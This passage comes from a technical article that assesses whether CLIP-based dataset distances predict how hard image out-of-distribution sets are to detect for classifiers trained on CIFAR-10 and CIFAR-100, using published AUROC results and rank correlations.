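The text distance gives its strangest result on SuperCIFAR-100, where SVHN's images of house numbers are slightly closer to the class names (0.7566) than the ID test images are (0.7581). With the original CIFAR-100 names, the ID images are clearly closer, at 0.7043 against 0.7511. The images are the same in both cases, so the broader names must be responsible. "Large man-made outdoor things" describes a photograph of a bridge less well than "bridge" does.

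Global distances ignore labels, so they should be the same for CIFAR-100 and SuperCIFAR-100. Most are close. For example, the FD for SVHN is 0.6222 for CIFAR-100 and 0.6208 for SuperCIFAR-100. But the FD of the ID test images is 0.0033 for CIFAR-100 and 0.0748 for SuperCIFAR-100, so the two calculations must have used different samples or one of them contains an error.

### What the study shows about difficulty

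Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rank 22 detectors within each of their near, mid and far groups. These ranks don't measure how difficult a set is, because two detectors with AUROCs of 99% and 98% on one set get the same ranks as two with 61% and 60% on another.

Their raw scores don't measure difficulty well either. One of their two metrics is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. If an operator accepts test images in order from most to least familiar, AUGRC is the share of all test images that the operator wrongly accepts, averaged over every possible stopping point, so lower is better.

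Suppose OOD images make up a share π of the list and the rest are ID images that the classifier labels correctly, as in this study. On average, the share of the list that comes before an OOD image is (1 − π) × AUROC + π/2. The operator accepts that image whenever the stopping point comes after it, so

AUGRC = π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + π²/2

With 9,000 in-distribution images, 9,000 OOD images and an AUROC of 90%, AUGRC is 0.15. Increasing the OOD images to 27,000 at the same AUROC raises AUGRC to 0.30, so the larger set looks twice as hard even though the detector separates it equally well. Within one set, the fraction of OOD images π is fixed, so AUGRC ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC.

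The groups do provide some information about which detector to choose. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier repeated their analysis with OpenOOD's near and far groups, eight detectors tied for best on the far sets for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. With their own grouping, one detector was best on the mid sets and two tied for best on the far sets. This suggests that the distances contain information that the near and far labels lose. However, the OpenOOD groups left out iSUN and both versions of LSUN, which are three of the four mid sets, so the results are not directly comparable.

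The revised version of the study tests more practically whether the distance matters. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a model to recommend a shortlist of detectors for a new classifier, using measurements of how tightly the classifier's embeddings cluster around their class centroids. The model also received the distance group in the first version, but they later removed it because an operator doesn't know in advance how far incoming images will be from the training data.

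A shortlist's regret is how much worse its best detector is than the best of all detectors. Without the distance group, the recommendations had 55% less regret than the strongest single detector on near sets, 75% on mid sets and 80% on far sets. With it, the reductions ranged from 51% to 84%. The distance group doesn't seem to have added much, though the two versions also differ in other ways, including the number of detectors. These figures are for a recommender that learned from one type of convolutional network and chose detectors for another. It did not work well for other families of networks.

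Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call CLIP distance a proxy for difficulty and describe how it can fail. CLIP may not capture the change that matters. It distinguishes poorly between aircraft variants or flower species, and in industrial inspection, similar models encode the type of object more than its defects, so scratched parts can lie close to undamaged ones. CLIP could likewise place a scan of a familiar organ with an unfamiliar disease close to a healthy scan. The medical benchmarks they cite compare detectors, and which detector does best depends on the variance of the data and the structure of the classes.

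The other failure occurs when the classifier relies on cues that CLIP gives little weight. A classifier that recognizes objects mainly by texture or background can be confident about images that are far from the training data in CLIP's space but share those cues with a known class. The detectors then fail on a far set as they would on a near one.

The length of the classifier's embeddings can also cause a mismatch. Apart from a constant, a class's logit is the length of the embedding times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the weight vector has length 1, an ID embedding has length 10 and lies 20° from it, and an OOD embedding has length 25 and lies 60° from it. The logits are 9.4 and 12.5, so a detector that uses the highest logit ranks the OOD image as more likely to be ID. A detector that uses only the angle ranks them correctly,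 with cosines of 0.94 and 0.50. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier believe that unusual lengths explain why logit-based detectors lose their lead on far sets. CLIP embeddings scaled to length 1 don't reflect these lengths.

### A rank test on CIFAR

Published detection results allow a direct test of the distances. Five of the eight OOD sets for CIFAR-10 also appear in OpenOOD v1.5: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, Places365, Textures and SVHN. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the AUROC on each for three detectors: MSP; CTM, which uses the cosine similarity to the closest class; and Scale, which rescales a network's activations. For a nearest-neighbour detector (KNN), *WeiPer* (2024) gives the results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) gives those on the other three sets. All the results are averages over three ResNet-18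 classifiers, and the KNN figures match the group averages that Zhang and colleagues published.

| OOD set | Rank by FD | Rank by centroid distance | MSP | KNN | CTM | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 1 | 87.19% | 89.73% | 88.66% | 81.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2 | 3 | 88.87% | 91.56% | 90.32% | 83.84% |
| Places365 | 3 | 5 | 88.92% | 91.77% | 90.52% | 86.41% |
| Textures | 4 | 4 | 89.89% | 93.16% | 91.93% | 83.93% |
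| SVHN | 5 | 2 | 91.46% | 92.67% | 91.45% | 84.63% |

The Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For five sets without ties, it equals 1 − D/20, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. FD ranks the sets exactly as MSP's AUROC does, so D is 0 and the correlation is 1. For the centroid distance, the ranks differ by 0, 1, 2, 0 and 3, so D is 14 and the correlation is 0.3.

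*CORE* (2026) reports results for two kinds of network on the corresponding five sets, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. Its ResNet-18 averages 79.3% on the near sets with MSP, about a point below the OpenOOD figure, so the two evidently come from different training runs. The next table gives the correlation of each distance with AUROC. A useful distance should have a positive correlation, meaning that more distant sets are easier to detect.

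| ID data and network | Detector | KID | FD | Centroid | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | MSP | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | KNN | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CTM | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Scale | 0.97 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | MSP | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | KNN | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
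| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | MSP | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | KNN | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

FD predicts detection difficulty better than both class-aware distances in seven of the eight rows, and is never worse than either. It is better even for CTM, a detector that finds the closest class. The conclusion is the same on CIFAR-10 when FPR95 replaces AUROC. For MSP, KNN and CTM, the correlations are then 0.9 to 1.0 for FD and 0.1 to 0.3 for the centroid distance.

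This is the opposite of what the argument for class-aware distances implies, but it is weak evidence for global distances in general because almost all of FD's advantage comes from SVHN. Without SVHN, the correlation with MSP on CIFAR-10 is 1.0 for FD and 0.8 for the centroid distance. On CIFAR-100, the two distances rank the remaining four sets in the same order, so they predict difficulty equally well for every detector. With MSP on the ResNet-18, both have a correlation of −0.8.

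SVHN is fairly easy for these detectors to detect, and FD is the only distance that places it farthest from both ID datasets. This may be because small classifiers are very sensitive to how images look, and FD reflects differences in appearance more fully than the distance to the nearest class does. KID is also a global distance, but it depends almost entirely on the means, and its correlations with CIFAR-100 range from −0.3 to 0.4. So comparing whole datasets isn't enough to rank them well.

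Five sets are also too few for a firm result. They can be ordered in 120 ways, so a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the AUROC order perfectly and about a 12% chance of reaching a correlation of at least 0.7. The perfect match with MSP depends on Places365 being 0.05 points easier than Tiny ImageNet, which is well within the variation between training runs. If those two sets swapped places, the correlation would be 0.9. The eight rows are not independent tests, since several use the same networks.

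The image sets may also differ slightly. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with CIFAR classes, while Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured distances on images from another benchmark's collection. Removing images of known classes should make a set both more distant and easier to detect.

### Comparing the two CIFAR datasets

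Class-aware distances do better when the ID data change. Detecting CIFAR-100 images with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 is much easier than the reverse. MSP's AUROC is 87.19% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 78.7% with CIFAR-100, and KNN's is 89.73% and 77.1%. FD is symmetric, so it can't show this difference. Its published values for the two directions, 0.1592 and 0.1590, differ only because of sampling.

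The centroid distance correctly ranks the two directions by difficulty. CIFAR-100 images lie 46° from the nearest CIFAR-10 centroid, 10° farther than CIFAR-10 test images. CIFAR-10 images lie 42° from the nearest CIFAR-100 centroid, only 7° farther than CIFAR-100 test images. The text distance gives the same order. A new image is more likely to resemble one of a hundred classes than one of ten, and a class-aware distance takes this into account.

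MSP does worse on all five OOD sets when the ID data are CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, and both class-aware distances are also smaller for every set. FD is clearly smaller for only four, because the fifth OOD set is the other CIFAR dataset and the FD between the two is the same in both directions. This favors class-aware distances, but it is only one comparison between two ID datasets. The classifiers' accuracy also falls from about 95% to 77%, which lowers MSP's AUROC regardless of the OOD images.

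MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is the easiest of OpenOOD's six sets for all four detectors when CIFAR-10 is the ID data, but the hardest of the eight sets in *CORE* for both detectors and both networks when CIFAR-100 is the ID data. On the ResNet-18, the AUROC of MSP falls from 92.63% to 68.0%. MNIST also accounts for most of the surprising result that far sets are harder than near ones for MSP on CIFAR-100. In the results from *CORE*, the average AUROC is 3.3 points lower on OpenOOD's four far sets than on the near sets, but only 0.7 points lower without MNIST.

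Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not measure MNIST, but it is possible to prove that FD could not rank it correctly both times. The square root of FD is a true distance between the fitted Gaussians, so it obeys the triangle inequality:

√FD(MNIST, CIFAR-10) ≤ √FD(MNIST, CIFAR-100) + √FD(CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10)

MNIST can be the farthest set from CIFAR-10 only if its FD exceeds SVHN's 0.70, whose square root is 0.84. The square root of the FD between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is 0.40, so the square root of the FD between MNIST and CIFAR-100 must be at least 0.84 − 0.40 = 0.44, which makes that FD at least 0.19. MNIST can be the closest set to CIFAR-100 only if the same FD is below 0.16. No set of images can meet both conditions, so better sampling would not solve the problem.

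### When only the farther sets remain

The distances succeed on CIFAR-10 partly because the test includes two near sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. These are the hardest sets for all four detectors, and every distance ranks CIFAR-100 first or second. A harder test is to rank only the sets that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier label mid or far. *DAVIS* (2026) reports the AUROC on all six for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

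| OOD set | Centroid distance in degrees | MSP | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 47° | 93.64% | 97.31% |
| iSUN | 48° | 91.18% | 92.87% |
| SVHN | 49° | 92.40% | 97.59% |
| LSUN, resized | 49° | 91.69% | 93.34% |
| Textures | 61° | 90.10% | 94.62% |
| Places365 | 66° | 88.38% | 89.62% |

For MSP, detection tends to get harder as the sets get farther from the class centroids. The correlation is −0.83 for the centroid distance and −0.89 for the text distance, compared with −0.62 for KID and −0.14 for FD. ASH, a detector that removes most activations, ranks the sets in the same order as MSP, so its correlations are the same. For KNN, FD again does best, with a correlation of 0.43, but it hardly predicts difficulty. The other three distances have negative correlations.

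Flaws in the images could explain some of this. Zhang and colleagues exclude the resized LSUN images from their benchmark because resizing left obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. Removing that set doesn't make the centroid distance a better predictor, because its correlation with MSP becomes −0.9. The cropped LSUN images are the closest to the class centroids and the easiest for MSP to detect.

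Resolution is another possible cause. A CIFAR classifier takes 32 × 32 pixel images, so it receives a shrunken version of any larger photograph. If CLIP received larger versions of the Places365 and Textures images, its distances would partly reflect detail missing from the classifier's input. Places365 and LSUN both show scenes, but Places365 lies 19° farther from the class centroids than the cropped LSUN images do, so a difference in content may not fully explain the gap.

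The near, mid and far groups have the same problems. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Places365 and Textures are both in the far group, but KNN on the ResNet-18 has an AUROC of 77.4% on Places365 and 84.7% on Textures. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10, a near set, is 77.1%, almost the same as on Places365. On the Wide ResNet, Places365 is slightly harder than CIFAR-10.

### How an average can hide the hard images

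Even a distance that worked perfectly for each image could rank whole sets wrongly, because all four measures reduce a set to averages. Suppose ID images lie between 0 and 2 units from their nearest class, with an average of 1, and a detector uses this distance as its score. Three OOD sets might look like this:

| OOD images | Average distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All at 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Half distributed like ID images, half at 9 | 5 | 75% |
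| Half distributed like ID images, half at 19 | 10 | 75% |

The two mixed sets reach only 75% because the detector does no better than chance on the overlapping half. The first two sets have the same average distance but very different difficulty. The last set is harder than the first, even though its average distance is twice as large.

If a share h of the OOD images overlaps completely with the ID data and the detector catches all the rest, the AUROC is 1 − h/2. Moving the distant images farther away increases the average distance without changing the AUROC. For example, MSP's AUROC of 87.19% on CIFAR-100 could result from an overlap of 26%. Real scores are less neatly divided, but the hard images in an OOD set can still be a minority that barely affects the average distance. The wide range of confusion log probabilities among the classes of CIFAR-100 suggests that this happens in practice.

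FD has the same weakness because it also uses averages. Its covariance term would reflect the greater spread of a mixed set, but this would increase the measured distance even though the overlapping half makes the set hard to detect.

A better summary would compare the distribution of individual distances with that of held-out ID images. The simplest way is to use the CLIP centroid distance as a detector and report its AUROC as the dataset distance, which would be 100% for the first set in the table and 75% for the other two. This would still be a fixed measure, since it doesn't depend on the classifier under test. It could also still be wrong for that classifier, because an image far from every class in CLIP's space may overlap with a class in the classifier's own space.

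### Predicting accuracy under a shift

Researchers have spent longer studying a related question, whether a distance can predict a classifier's accuracy on new images of the known classes. In 2021, Weijian Deng and Liang Zheng made many test sets from one labelled dataset by rotating the images, rescaling the objects or replacing the backgrounds. Accuracy tended to be lower on sets farther from the training data by Fréchet distance, so they could use the distance to estimate accuracy without labels.

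In the same year, however, Devin Guillory and colleagues tested a range of distances, including FD and MMD, and found that none reliably estimated accuracy under distribution shift. The two results are compatible. When all the test sets are made by changing the same images in similar ways, a stronger change both increases the distance and lowers accuracy. Natural test sets differ in many ways at once, and a large difference in lighting may lower accuracy less than a small difference in shape. OOD sets collected from different sources are more like natural test sets than like altered copies of the same images.

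Guillory and colleagues had more success with the difference of confidences, which is the classifier's average highest softmax probability on familiar test images minus its average on the new ones. If the average falls from 92% to 80%, the estimated loss of accuracy is 12 points. This measure reduced the error in estimating accuracy by almost half on several natural shifts. Unlike a CLIP distance, it is computed from the classifier's outputs, so it can differ between two networks that receive the same images.

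Accuracy has no meaning for an OOD set because none of its images belongs to a known class. The difference of confidences is still easy to compute, and it would probably predict the AUROC of MSP well, but only because it is the difference between average MSP scores. It has no such connection to KNN or Mahalanobis distance. It also averages over the whole set, so a minority of confidently misclassified images could again make a set much harder than one would predict from the difference of confidences.
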